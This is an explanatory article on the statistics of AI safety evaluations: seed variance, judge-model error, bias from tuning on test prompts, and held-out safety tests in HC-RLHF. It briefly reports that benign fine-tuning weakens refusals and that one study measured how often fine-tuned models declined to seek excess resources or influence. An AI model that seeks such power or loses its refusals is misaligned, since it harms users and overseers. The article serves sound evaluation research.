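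### What changes when only the seed changes

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the effect of the seed. They fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two public sets of ordinary questions and answers. Earlier studies had found that such fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. They trained each model on each dataset five times, using a different seed each time, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every copy 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench prompt set and used a judge model to count how many the copy fulfilled.

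Results varied most among the Llama models trained for four passes over Dolly, which fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed. An ordinary significance test comparing the models with the highest and lowest rates would give a *p* of about 0.001. Those two models probably do differ, but because of the seed, since they were trained on the same data with the same method.

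That case overstates the usual effect of a seed, because it is the most extreme of many and probably includes some luck in sampling the answers. The range of five random draws averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The part that comes from training must be smaller, so the 3 points in the example above are toward the high end of what these experiments suggest.

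Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four pairings of model and dataset, despite the variation between seeds. They also tested each model at temperature 0, at which the software always takes the most probable word, and at 0.7, at which the choice is partly random. Averaged over the five seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models were always more harmful at 0.7, while temperature made no discernible difference to the Mistral models. But the ranges for the Llama models overlapped so much that a researcher with only one run could have reached a different conclusion.

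Other evidence suggests that seeds sometimes matter very little. Kaplan fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how often the model declined to take more resources or influence than a task required. When all the advice was harmful, that rate fell by 12.1 points with one seed and 12.4 with another. When three-quarters of it was harmful, the rate fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points. But two runs are too few to estimate the spread well, and each figure has a confidence interval several points wide. Wang compared many pairs of models that differed only in the training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would produce on NQ, a set of factual questions, and fewer than chance would produce on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

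None of these experiments measures how the random seed affects safety training itself, which may be more or less stable than the fine-tuning that weakens it. A team that proposes a new method therefore has to measure how much its own results vary between seeds.

The usual objection to repeating training runs is cost, which is a serious problem for large models because five runs cost five times as much as one. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge this but ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model would be worth more than single runs of five different models. The cost is modest for small models. The researchers paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Alpaca and $37.95 to do so once on Dolly, and they repeated only the Alpaca run with different seeds.

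### Asking the same question again

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how often a model's response to a harmful request changes when the request is repeated. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. They answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labeled the 70,080 answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. For 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

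Larsen then compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label of the 20. They matched 92.5 percent of the time, so a test with one answer per prompt misclassifies about 7.5 percent of prompts. This figure combines four temperatures, whereas most safety tests use one. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and used the majority label of five answers as the standard, a single answer was wrong 1.3 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 9.7 percent at temperature 1. Using three answers per prompt reduced the error at temperature 1 to 5.2 percent.

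Errors in the two directions partly cancel, so a misclassification rate of 7.5 percent puts the overall score off by less than 7.5 points. Larsen's data allow a rough estimate of how much sampling the answers affects the score. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, 94.4 percent of Llama's answers had the most common label for their prompt. The variance from sampling is therefore at most 0.056 per prompt, which gives a standard error of at most 2.4 points on 100 prompts. Llama refused 79.3 percent of the time, so the total variance of a refused-or-not verdict is 0.793 × 0.207, or 0.164. Sampling accounts for at most about a third of that, and differences between prompts account for the rest.

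The instability is also concentrated in a few kinds of request. A request's label counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed. This happened for 89 percent of the 112 requests for copyrighted text and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A prompt set with many borderline requests will give noisier scores than a set of the same size with plainly dangerous requests.

When two models answer the same prompts, much of the variation between prompts cancels, so random variation between sampled answers makes up a larger share of what remains. Wang measured the variation between prompts, which he calls data noise, and the variation between answers to the same prompt, which he calls prediction noise, for more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons.

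That matters because researchers can reduce prediction noise without writing new questions. If they average *k* answers per question from each model, the variance of the difference between two models is:

Var(difference) = [V(data) + V(prediction)/*k*]/*n*

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. If it were exactly half, the two variances would be in the ratio 1 to 4, and averaging five answers per question instead of using one would reduce the total variance from 5 units to 1.8. The standard error would fall by 40 percent, as much as it would with 2.8 times as many questions. Wang's example for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, combines the gain from averaging with the gain from pairing. Two models scored separately must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be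 significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Using five times as many questions, with the same number of answers, would have reduced the variance on MATH500 from 5 units to 1. A team that can choose should therefore add prompts before repeating answers. Repeated answers are better when the list of prompts is fixed, as with the 83 prompts from the Safe RLHF repository, or when good new prompts are hard to write.

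Averaging also helps less at low temperatures. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. Wang's tests all have correct answers, so refusals may behave differently. Larsen's models gave the same verdict every time on most prompts, which leaves less noise for averaging to remove.

Some researchers run the same questions several times and report the spread of the results as the score's error. This captures prediction noise but leaves out data noise. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, uses intervals of this kind. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated them for 17 models. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard. When Messing accounted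 for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to them, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### The judge as a measuring instrument

A judge can make both random and systematic errors. Random errors vary each time the judge scores the same answer, so averaging several scores reduces them. Systematic errors shift the scores in the same direction every time, so averaging doesn't remove them, just as averaging several readings from a bathroom scale that reads two pounds too heavy still gives a weight that is two pounds too heavy.

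The random error of a good judge model is small. Kaplan had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score the same 600 answers twice, and it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons, and the tested models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. But the judge's error can depend on which model wrote the answers. Larsen looked at prompts to which a model had given exactly the same answer five times. The judge gave these identical answers different labels for 9 of 154 prompts with Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 with Llama.

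Messing's results seem to contradict Kaplan's, because the judge was the largest source of variance in Messing's safety test. Four commercial models gave 141 answers to 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Three judge models classified each answer eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 verdicts. Disagreement between the judges about particular answers accounted for 44 percent of the total variance, while the wording and the temperature each accounted for less than 5 percent. The judges agreed about most answers and disagreed about a small group of borderline cases.

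The two findings are compatible because Kaplan and Messing measured different errors. Kaplan repeated the scoring with one judge, which shows random error. Messing compared several judges, which also shows consistent differences in how strictly they score. A paper's score can therefore stay nearly the same when the same judge repeats the scoring, but change considerably with a different judge.

In Larsen's data, two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled the same 35,005 answers and agreed on 89.1 percent of them. The models' refusal rate was 87 percent by Llama's labels and 80 percent by Claude's. This 7-point gap is larger than many of the improvements that safety papers report.

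Kaplan cites Messing for the finding that reported standard errors are typically 40 to 60 percent too small. The April 2026 version of Messing's paper supports that range, with the usual standard error 43 percent too small on the safety test and 57 percent too small on the MMLU exam questions. Nominal 95 percent intervals on the safety test contained the true value only 80 percent of the time. The current version gives larger figures, 53 to 70 percent, for the safety test and a test of political ideology. If a standard error is 43 percent too small, the interval should be about 1.75 times as wide, and if it is 70 percent too small, more than three times as wide. These percentages depend on the judges and prompts Messing chose, so other researchers cannot simply apply them as a correction.

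Messing advises using several judges. On the safety test, three judges, each given three wordings of the instructions, would roughly halve the standard error compared with one judge and one wording. This would require nine times as many verdicts, or 1,269. All 50,760 verdicts cost about $12, so these would cost about 30 cents.

### When the judge is harder on one model

Kaplan argues that researchers can still compare two models using a biased judge if it is equally strict with both, because the bias cancels when they subtract one score from the other. Kaplan is right about that case, although even then the judge's errors make the measured difference smaller than the real one. The bias doesn't cancel if the judge's errors depend on the model, which can happen because safety training often changes the style of a model's answers as well as their content.

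Beyer and colleagues collected 5,269,564 answers from 25 models to 300 HarmBench prompts, under ten kinds of attack, and scored them all with two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT uses a stricter definition of a successful attack and so gave lower attack success rates. The gap between the judges varied by up to 24 percent across models and up to 25 percent across attacks, so the choice of judge can affect comparisons. The gap varied considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral model. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so they could not tell which judge was wrong. In a separate re-analysis, using human labels removed a significant difference in safety between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

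*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 HarmBench prompts, and used the StrongREJECT judge to select the answers that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these on a five-point scale, where 3 or more counted as harmful, and found only 1,437 harmful. (The paper's introduction says 6,442 answers were rated, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642.)

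The team then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent for a larger Gemma model.

The raters saw only answers that one judge had already flagged. This left out the obvious refusals, which judges classify easily, so these numbers don't show that judges are wrong half the time in general. The result is still troubling because reported attack success rates count flagged answers as successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the team corrected for false alarms.

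Combining judges did not solve the problem, because for several kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong according to the human labels. Adding judges, as Messing recommends, protects a paper against having picked an unusually strict or lenient one, but not against mistakes that all the judges share.

### Correcting the score with human labels

A small calculation shows how an uneven judge creates a false gain. Suppose an old model and a new one both give harmful answers to 10 percent of 1,000 requests. The judge catches 90 percent of the harmful answers from either model. But the old model tends to discuss a request at length before declining it, and the judge wrongly flags 10 percent of its harmless answers. The new model declines briefly, and the judge wrongly flags only 2 percent. The reported rates are then:

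- old model: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18 percent
- new model: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8 percent

Harmful answers appear to have fallen by 40 percent, and a significance test gives *p* < 0.00001. Testing on more prompts would only make this false result look more certain. If the judge had wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless answers from both models, both would have scored 18 percent and the comparison would have been fair.

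People do not need to label all 2,000 answers to correct this. For each model separately, they can label a random sample of the answers that the judge flagged and another of the answers that it passed. If the judge flags a share *r* of all answers, and people find that a share *a* of the flagged answers and a share *b* of the passed answers are harmful, the corrected rate is:

corrected rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

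For the old model, people would find about 50 percent of the flagged answers harmful and 1.2 percent of the passed ones. The corrected rate is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.012, or 10 percent. For the new model, they would find 83 percent of the flagged answers harmful and 1.1 percent of the passed ones. Its corrected rate is also 10 percent, so the correction removes the false gain.

The correction adds uncertainty because *a* and *b* are estimated from samples. With 100 flagged and 100 passed answers from each model, or 400 labels in all, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points. That is small enough to expose a false gain of 7 points but not one of 2 points. Labelers also need to sample each model separately, because a single correction for both would assume that the judge treats them alike, which is in doubt.

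*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler version that multiplies the reported rate by *a* and leaves out the second term, since nobody labeled the answers that the judge had passed. In the example, this gives 9 percent for both models instead of 10. The shortfall would be larger if the judge missed more harmful answers, and a judge that missed more of them from one model than from the other could create a false gain. As a lighter check, Beyer and colleagues suggest reading about 100 answers by hand for every new method. This can reveal a badly miscalibrated judge, but 100 answers are too few to correct a small difference.

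Human labels are a better standard than a judge model's, but they contain errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* rechecked 90 of the labels it had bought from an outside service and agreed with 95 percent of them. The labels also depend on what the instructions count as harmful. That paper counted a partial answer with warnings as harmful. When Larsen did the same, the label changed between tries for 17.8 percent of prompts, compared with 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial answers as safe.

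## What happens when settings are chosen on the test prompts?

Teams usually train many versions of a model with different hyperparameters and report the one that did best, but the calculations so far assume only one version. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters and the model it produces. Test-tuning means choosing between configurations by their scores on the same prompts used for the reported result. The winning score is too high on average because this choice favors configurations that got lucky on those prompts. Similarly, if you flip 20 fair coins ten times each, the coin with the most heads will usually seem biased toward heads.

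### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

Suppose a team trains ten configurations, each with a true win rate of exactly 50 percent against an older model. The team tests them all on 83 prompts, with no ties. The standard error of each win rate is 0.5/√83, or 5.5 percentage points, so the ten results scatter around 50 percent by chance. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 5.5 is 8.4 points. If the team reports its best configuration, the win rate will typically be about 58 percent, even though none of the ten is better than the older model.

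The errors are not fully independent, because all ten configurations answer the same prompts and compete with the same answers from the older model. If the older model happened to do badly on those prompts, all ten win rates rise together. This shared luck doesn't affect which configuration comes out on top, and it averages out to zero, so only the rest of the error inflates the winner. If *r* is the correlation between the configurations' errors, the formula is:

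average excess = *m* × standard error × √(1 − *r*)

Here *m* is the average of the highest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for *k* = 10, 1.87 for *k* = 20 and 2.53 for *k* = 108. The table gives the results for 83 prompts. Its last column is the chance that at least one worthless configuration reaches 51 wins, the fewest that count as significant.

| Configurations | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, correlation 0.5 | Chance of a "significant" win (independent / correlation 0.5) |
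|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 percent / 2 percent |
| 10 | 8.4 points | 6.0 points | 22 percent / 14 percent |
| 20 | 10.2 points | 7.2 points | 39 percent / 20 percent |
| 108 | 13.9 points | 9.8 points | 93 percent / 40 percent |

The excess grows slowly with the number of configurations, so most of it comes from the first few. A stricter significance threshold, such as the Bonferroni correction, would reduce the false alarms in the last column, but the winning estimate would be just as inflated.

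Attack success rates have the same problem, except that choosing the best configuration makes them look too low. If ten configurations each fulfill 10 percent of harmful requests and a team tests them on 100 prompts, the lowest of the ten rates will average 5.7 percent when the errors are independent. The chosen configuration therefore appears to reduce harm by more than 40 percent, even though all ten are equally harmful.

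Choosing the highest scorer inflates its score most when all the configurations are equally good. When some are better than others, the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. Suppose the true win rates of the ten configurations have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the same as the measurement error, and the errors are independent. The winner's score will then average 11.9 points above the mean of the ten, of which 6 points are real and 6 are luck. If the true rates vary twice as much, the winner will average 18.9 points above the mean, of which only 3.8 are luck. Trying many configurations is therefore a sensible way to build a better model, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose the winner.

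### Choosing when to stop

Developers usually save several copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A team that reports the checkpoint with the best safety score on the test prompts has chosen the highest of several noisy numbers, even if it used only one set of hyperparameters. Early stopping, which ends training once a score stops improving, has the same effect if that score comes from the test prompts.

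Clinical trials have a version of this problem. Patients join over months or years, and researchers often analyze the results before the trial ends. Suppose a drug has no effect and the researchers test for significance at *p* < 0.05 after each fifth of the patients, stopping at the first significant result. They will find a significant difference about 14 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent with a single test. With ten tests, they will find one about 19 percent of the time.

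Trial protocols therefore fix the schedule of looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule requires a *p* below about 0.016 at every look in a trial with five. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 rule requires a *p* below about 0.000005 at the first of five looks, and the threshold rises to about 0.04 at the last. Interim results usually go to an independent committee, which keeps them from influencing the people who run the trial.

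The parallel is imperfect because a trial tests the same treatment on a growing number of patients, while training tests a changing model on the same prompts. Neighboring checkpoints give similar answers, so their errors are closely correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, the best of ten equally good checkpoints on 83 prompts looks on average only 2.7 points better than it is, compared with 8.4 if their errors were independent. But a team that saves ten checkpoints for each of ten configurations has 100 candidates to choose from.

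Naming the checkpoint in advance is the simplest equivalent of a trial protocol. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports its main comparison at training step 300 for every model and reports some longer runs of 1,000 steps separately. A fixed step prevents selection bias only if the researchers chose it without looking at the test scores.

Researchers who don't fix their settings in advance have a lot of freedom in what they report. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measured the harmfulness of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model during fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. Harmfulness generally fell from one pass through the data to the next. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model was much less harmful than at the start on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another prompt set, BeaverTails-Intent. A team could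 have reported either an improvement or a decline in safety, depending on which prompt set it chose.

### How common is test-tuning?

Test-tuning is common in machine learning, although textbooks forbid it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known examples. The official labels for many test sets are secret, so researchers report results on the validation data, which they also use for tuning. The developers of BERT, an influential language model, searched exhaustively for the settings that did best on GLUE's development data. For the smaller tasks, they also ran several random restarts and kept the best run. The official example code for PyTorch, a popular programming library, scores an image model after every pass through the training data and keeps the best-scoring checkpoint.

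In the safety paper *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) call tuning on the test set "standard practice". They explain that DirectHarm and HexPhi, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, have no separate validation split, and say that all the relevant earlier work also tuned on the test prompts.

Their method repairs a model that has become less safe through fine-tuning on an ordinary task. They train a second model on examples of safe answers, find the layers of the fine-tuned model that have moved in an unsafe direction, and blend only those layers with the matching layers of the safe model. A threshold determines which layers count as unsafe, and a weight determines how much of the safe model goes into the blend. To choose the safe model, they trained versions on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the one with the lowest harmfulness on DirectHarm and HexPhi, the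 same test sets they used for their safety results.

To check for overfitting, Djuhera and colleagues repeated the tuning for one model and one task, Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on GSM8K. They tuned on 20 percent of the data and tested on the other 80 percent. The best threshold was about 0.7, close to the value they had found using all the data. They describe the new scores as statistically consistent with the main results but give no figures. They conclude that searching on the full set does not lead to overfitting.

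This check is weaker than it sounds because the two scores come from almost the same model on mostly the same prompts. The threshold barely changed, and the held-out part would have 320 of DirectHarm's 400 prompts, all of which also contributed to the original score. The two scores would typically agree to within about a point whether or not luck had inflated the original. The check also doesn't appear to have repeated the choice of the safe model.

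The pattern of results in *SafeMERGE* is better evidence for the method. Safety improved steadily as the threshold rose and the method blended in more layers, as it would if the effect were real. For Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, the rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm fell from 28.3 percent after fine-tuning to 8.8 percent, far more than selection could explain. The lead over the safest rival method, which scored 11.9 percent, is only 3.1 points. At a rate of 8.8 percent on 400 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the best of 20 equally good configurations would look 1.9 to 2.6 points better than it is. But Djuhera and colleagues also tuned the rival methods, which should have made those look better than they are too.

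Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger search in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They wanted to know which 1,200 training examples make a model safest, and first needed settings for training on so few. They trained a model with every combination of six learning rates, three numbers of passes through the data and six batch sizes (the number of examples the model processes at once), for a total of 108 configurations. They measured unsafe answers on two prompt sets, SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, and measured over-refusal on XSTest for 60 of the configurations.

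Li and colleagues then used the winning settings to compare five ways of selecting training examples. Four of the six safety scores in that comparison come from SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, whose prompts they had also used to choose the settings. This overlap does limited harm because the search used training examples from a different dataset, and all five methods then received the same settings. The search therefore did not pick a lucky run of the method they favored.

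A different bias is possible, though. They write that the chosen settings provide a good fit and clearly highlight "the differences in the data". If they preferred settings that made the five methods look different, the differences they report are probably larger than other settings would usually give. Their method also had the lowest unsafe rates on the two prompt sets not used in the search, but on one of those it beat the runner-up by a single prompt, with 26 unsafe answers out of 155 against 27.

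The paper's main comparison, between the team's finished dataset and much larger ones, uses different settings. Li and colleagues say they tuned these on a validation set, so the 108-configuration search did not inflate the main result.

### Evidence that the harm is limited

Fregonara and colleagues measured the damage directly by training 36,000 models. They used two image-style tests, CIFAR-10 and a small artificial one called MNIST-1D, and three language tests from GLUE. For each test they took eight types of model and repeated the following procedure 30 times with each:

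1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 configurations at random, including the seed, and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Subtract the first model's test score from the second's.

The difference is the inflation from test-tuning. The table shows its range across the eight types of model. It also shows how many of the 28 pairs of models changed places in a typical run when every model was test-tuned, and how many changed places between two runs without test-tuning.

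| Test | Inflation | Pairs reordered by test-tuning every model | Pairs reordered between ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| CoLA | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| RTE | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 2.5 | 5.2 |

For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and test, choosing settings on the test prompts inflated the score by less than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. When Fregonara and colleagues averaged the scores over all 30 runs, choosing every model's settings this way left the rankings unchanged on three tests and swapped one pair of nearly equal models on each of the other two. The best model stayed the same on all five tests.

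The rankings stay mostly the same because tuning on the test set raises every model's score by about the same amount. If only one model is tuned this way, its score rises relative to the others. When Fregonara and colleagues compared one model's test-tuned score with its rivals' validation-tuned scores, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival, compared with 2 of 40 when all were test-tuned.

The findings are less reassuring than they first appear, for two reasons. First, the near-perfect rankings are averages over 30 runs, but a safety paper often has only one, and in a single run tuning on the test set reordered between one and four pairs. Second, comparing the inflation with the variation between runs can mislead, because averaging more runs reduces random variation but not the inflation. With 30 runs, an inflation of one standard deviation is more than five times the standard error of the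 average.

Earlier work on image recognition supports the same conclusion. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection process as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and the better models generally lost less. Researchers had reused the original test sets for years, and many people expected newer models to have fitted the quirks of those sets. If that had produced the progress, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Accuracy more likely fell because the new images were slightly harder.

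### Do these results apply to safety papers?

Safety prompt sets are much smaller than benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, whose original test set has 10,000 images. At the same success rate, a list of 83 prompts has about 11 times the sampling error. Even RTE, where Fregonara and colleagues found the most inflation, started from a pool of 2,767 examples. If a test set from that pool had 300 to 900 examples, 83 prompts would have two to three times its sampling error, and the inflation should grow in proportion, to several points. The calculation for 83 prompts gives about the same result.

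The reassuring result also holds only if researchers tune every method equally. Djuhera and colleagues tuned the rival methods, but many safety papers take the rivals' settings from earlier publications. *Safety Anchor* (2026) uses the officially recommended configurations for three rival methods and sets the strength of its own method to 50. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) copies the rivals' hyperparameters "verbatim" from the original papers where possible.

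A team that tunes its own method on the test prompts but leaves rival methods at their published settings gives its own method two advantages. The first is real, because the tuned settings suit the new models and data, while the published ones were chosen for others. The second is luck, because the team selects settings that scored well partly by chance on those prompts. In the earlier example, each advantage was worth 6 points. Teams still have a respectable reason to use published settings, since a method's inventors presumably chose good ones and copying them protects a team from the suspicion that it sabotaged the competition.

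Many safety papers also report a win rate against one fixed, older model. Because that model's answers do not change, the win rate includes the full boost that the new method gets from tuning on the test prompts.

Finally, Fregonara and colleagues drew their configurations at random, without using earlier results to choose the next one. People who tune by hand look at a score, change something and try again. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that this adaptive approach could cause more overfitting, although they had not seen it used to tune on test sets. Safety researchers do score many settings on the prompts they use for reporting, as Wachi and colleagues did in their sweep for SACPO. Automated researchers, which are AI agents that run such experiments, can try far more settings.

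### Learning from the test set one score at a time

An extreme example shows why sequential choices can do more damage. Suppose 21 programs answer a test of 83 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. A researcher who sees only each program's total score reverses all the answers of any program that scored below half, then takes a majority vote of the 21 programs on each question.

The best single program, after any reversal, would get about 62 percent of the questions right, and the majority vote would get about 66 percent. With 81 programs, the best one would get 65 percent and the vote about 78 percent. On new questions, all of these would be right half the time. Each score contains a little information about the correct answers. The vote combines the information from all the scores, whereas picking the best program uses only one.

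If someone fixes *k* candidates in advance and tests them on *n* items, the error of the most misleading score grows roughly with √(log *k*/*n*). If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, with √(*k*/*n*), but only in the worst case, where someone exploits the scores very efficiently. A researcher who adjusts a learning rate a few times is much closer to the first case, which helps explain why Recht and colleagues found so little harm from years of test-set reuse.

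Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). The researcher never sees the held-out set. A program keeps it and answers questions about the score of a candidate model as follows:

1. It calculates the candidate's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the training score. The researcher then learns almost nothing about the held-out data, except that the candidate has not overfitted badly.
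3. If the scores differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Adding noise to the scores from a held-out set makes it hard for researchers to learn about individual items. This idea comes from differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics without revealing anyone's personal data. Dwork and colleagues proved that a held-out set can stay valid for many more sequential questions when researchers see noisy scores instead of exact ones.

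The method is a poor fit for most safety tests. The added noise has to be large enough to hide the influence of any single item. A little noise is enough with many thousands of items, but the noise needed with 83 would overwhelm the score. The method also requires training data that resemble the test prompts, so that the two scores can be compared. A small team would usually do better to collect more prompts and keep some out of the tuning.

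### Separating tuning from testing

The standard solution is to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints on separate validation data. The expected inflation is then zero, however many configurations the team tried. Splitting the 83 prompts would leave about 42 for the final test, with a standard error of 7.7 points, so a team needs additional prompts for validation. These are easy to get from public datasets. Li and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from one and rewrote 500 from another for their validation sets, and *Beyond Average Safety* holds out 700 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails data for its evaluation.

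A development set can resemble the test set too closely. If both contain near-copies of the same requests, a configuration that scores well on one by chance will probably score well on the other, and both scores will overstate its safety on other kinds of requests. Using prompts from different sources for development and testing reduces this risk.

When extra prompts are hard to find, nested selection makes better use of a short list. Suppose a team has already scored ten configurations on all 83 prompts:

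1. Divide the prompts at random into five groups of 16 or 17.
2. Set one group aside and find the configuration with the best score on the other four.
3. Record how that configuration did on the group set aside.
4. Repeat for each group and combine the five results.

Every prompt counts once toward the final score, and no prompt is used both to choose a model and to score that same model. If all ten configurations have a true score of 50 percent, the combined score will average 50 percent instead of 56 to 58. The team can compute it from the verdicts it already has, without training more models or collecting more judgments.

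The result describes the whole procedure of tuning on about 66 prompts and keeping the best-scoring configuration. Different groups of prompts may favor different configurations, so the result isn't exactly the score of the model the team eventually releases. The procedure also doesn't correct for any earlier selection in which the team discarded weaker configurations after seeing their scores on all 83 prompts, so it has to include every configuration the team tried.

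Testing on held-out prompts removes the part of a tuning advantage that comes from luck, but a method that was tuned more may still score higher because its settings are better. A fair comparison therefore also needs equal tuning budgets, with the same number of configurations and a similarly sensible range of settings for each method. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lorenzo Brigato and colleagues, who tuned only three hyperparameters of a standard image classifier on validation data and found that it outperformed several specialized methods. A new method can seem better than an old one mainly because its inventors spent more time tuning it.

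Using the same settings for every dataset can still be unfair. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues trained on every dataset with the same hyperparameters, which isolates the effect of the data at those settings. But they had tuned the hyperparameters for their own dataset of 2,400 examples, and the other datasets, which had up to 262,000, might have produced better results with different ones.

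If a team has tuned on the test prompts, trying the same number of configurations for each method at least keeps the comparison roughly fair. Suppose a team tries 108 configurations of its own method and four of a rival's, and scores both against the same older model on 83 prompts. If the errors are independent, picking the best configuration of each adds 13.9 points to the new method's win rate and 5.7 to the rival's. The new method would seem about 8 points better even if the two were equally good.

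### The safety test in HC-RLHF

The held-out safety test that Chittepu and colleagues built into HC-RLHF separates tuning from testing within the training algorithm itself. HC-RLHF belongs to a family called Seldonian algorithms, which let the user specify an undesirable behavior and the highest acceptable probability of returning a model that shows it. The user sets a limit on average harm and a failure probability *δ*, which was 0.1 in the experiments. The algorithm then has three steps:

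1. It divides the prompts into a training part and a safety-test part.
2. Using only the training part, it looks for the most helpful model whose estimated harm, plus a safety margin, is below the limit.
3. It has this model answer the safety-test prompts, scores the answers with the learned harm model and calculates an upper confidence limit on average harm. If this is within the user's limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can go back to the original model.

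The upper confidence limit in the last step is:

upper limit = average harm score + *t* × *s*/√*m*

Here *m* is the number of safety-test prompts, *s* is the standard deviation of the harm scores, and *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution. For *δ* = 0.1 and 4,000 prompts, *t* is 1.28. If *s* were 5, the average harm score would have to be at least 0.10 below the limit to pass. With 83 prompts, it would have to be at least 0.71 below.

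The safety margin in the second step addresses the selection bias shown in the table for 83 prompts. Training compares a huge number of slightly different models on the same data, so the final model will look less harmful on those data than it is. A model that only just met the limit in training would probably fail the test. Chittepu and colleagues therefore made the margin several times larger than an ordinary confidence interval would require. The margin makes the model more likely to pass, but the guarantee comes entirely from the test on untouched prompts.

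The algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the upper confidence limit falls below the model's true average harm. With a valid 90 percent limit, this happens at most 10 percent of the time. A run therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of returning an unsafe model, however the training step chose the candidate.

That does not mean that at least 90 percent of the models it returns are safe. If every candidate were slightly over the limit, nearly 10 percent of runs could still return a model, and all of those models would be unsafe. The other runs would count as safe because they return nothing.

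The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The safety-test prompts must be independent samples, and their average score must follow a normal distribution. With 4,000 prompts the second condition is nearly always close to true. For bounded scores, Chittepu and colleagues offer a more cautious alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need it.
- Users must send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common, or that people may rephrase them to avoid detection.
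- The learned harm model must measure harm correctly. If it misses a kind of harmful answer, the confidence limit will miss it too.
- The limit applies to average harm, so a few very harmful answers can hide among many harmless ones.

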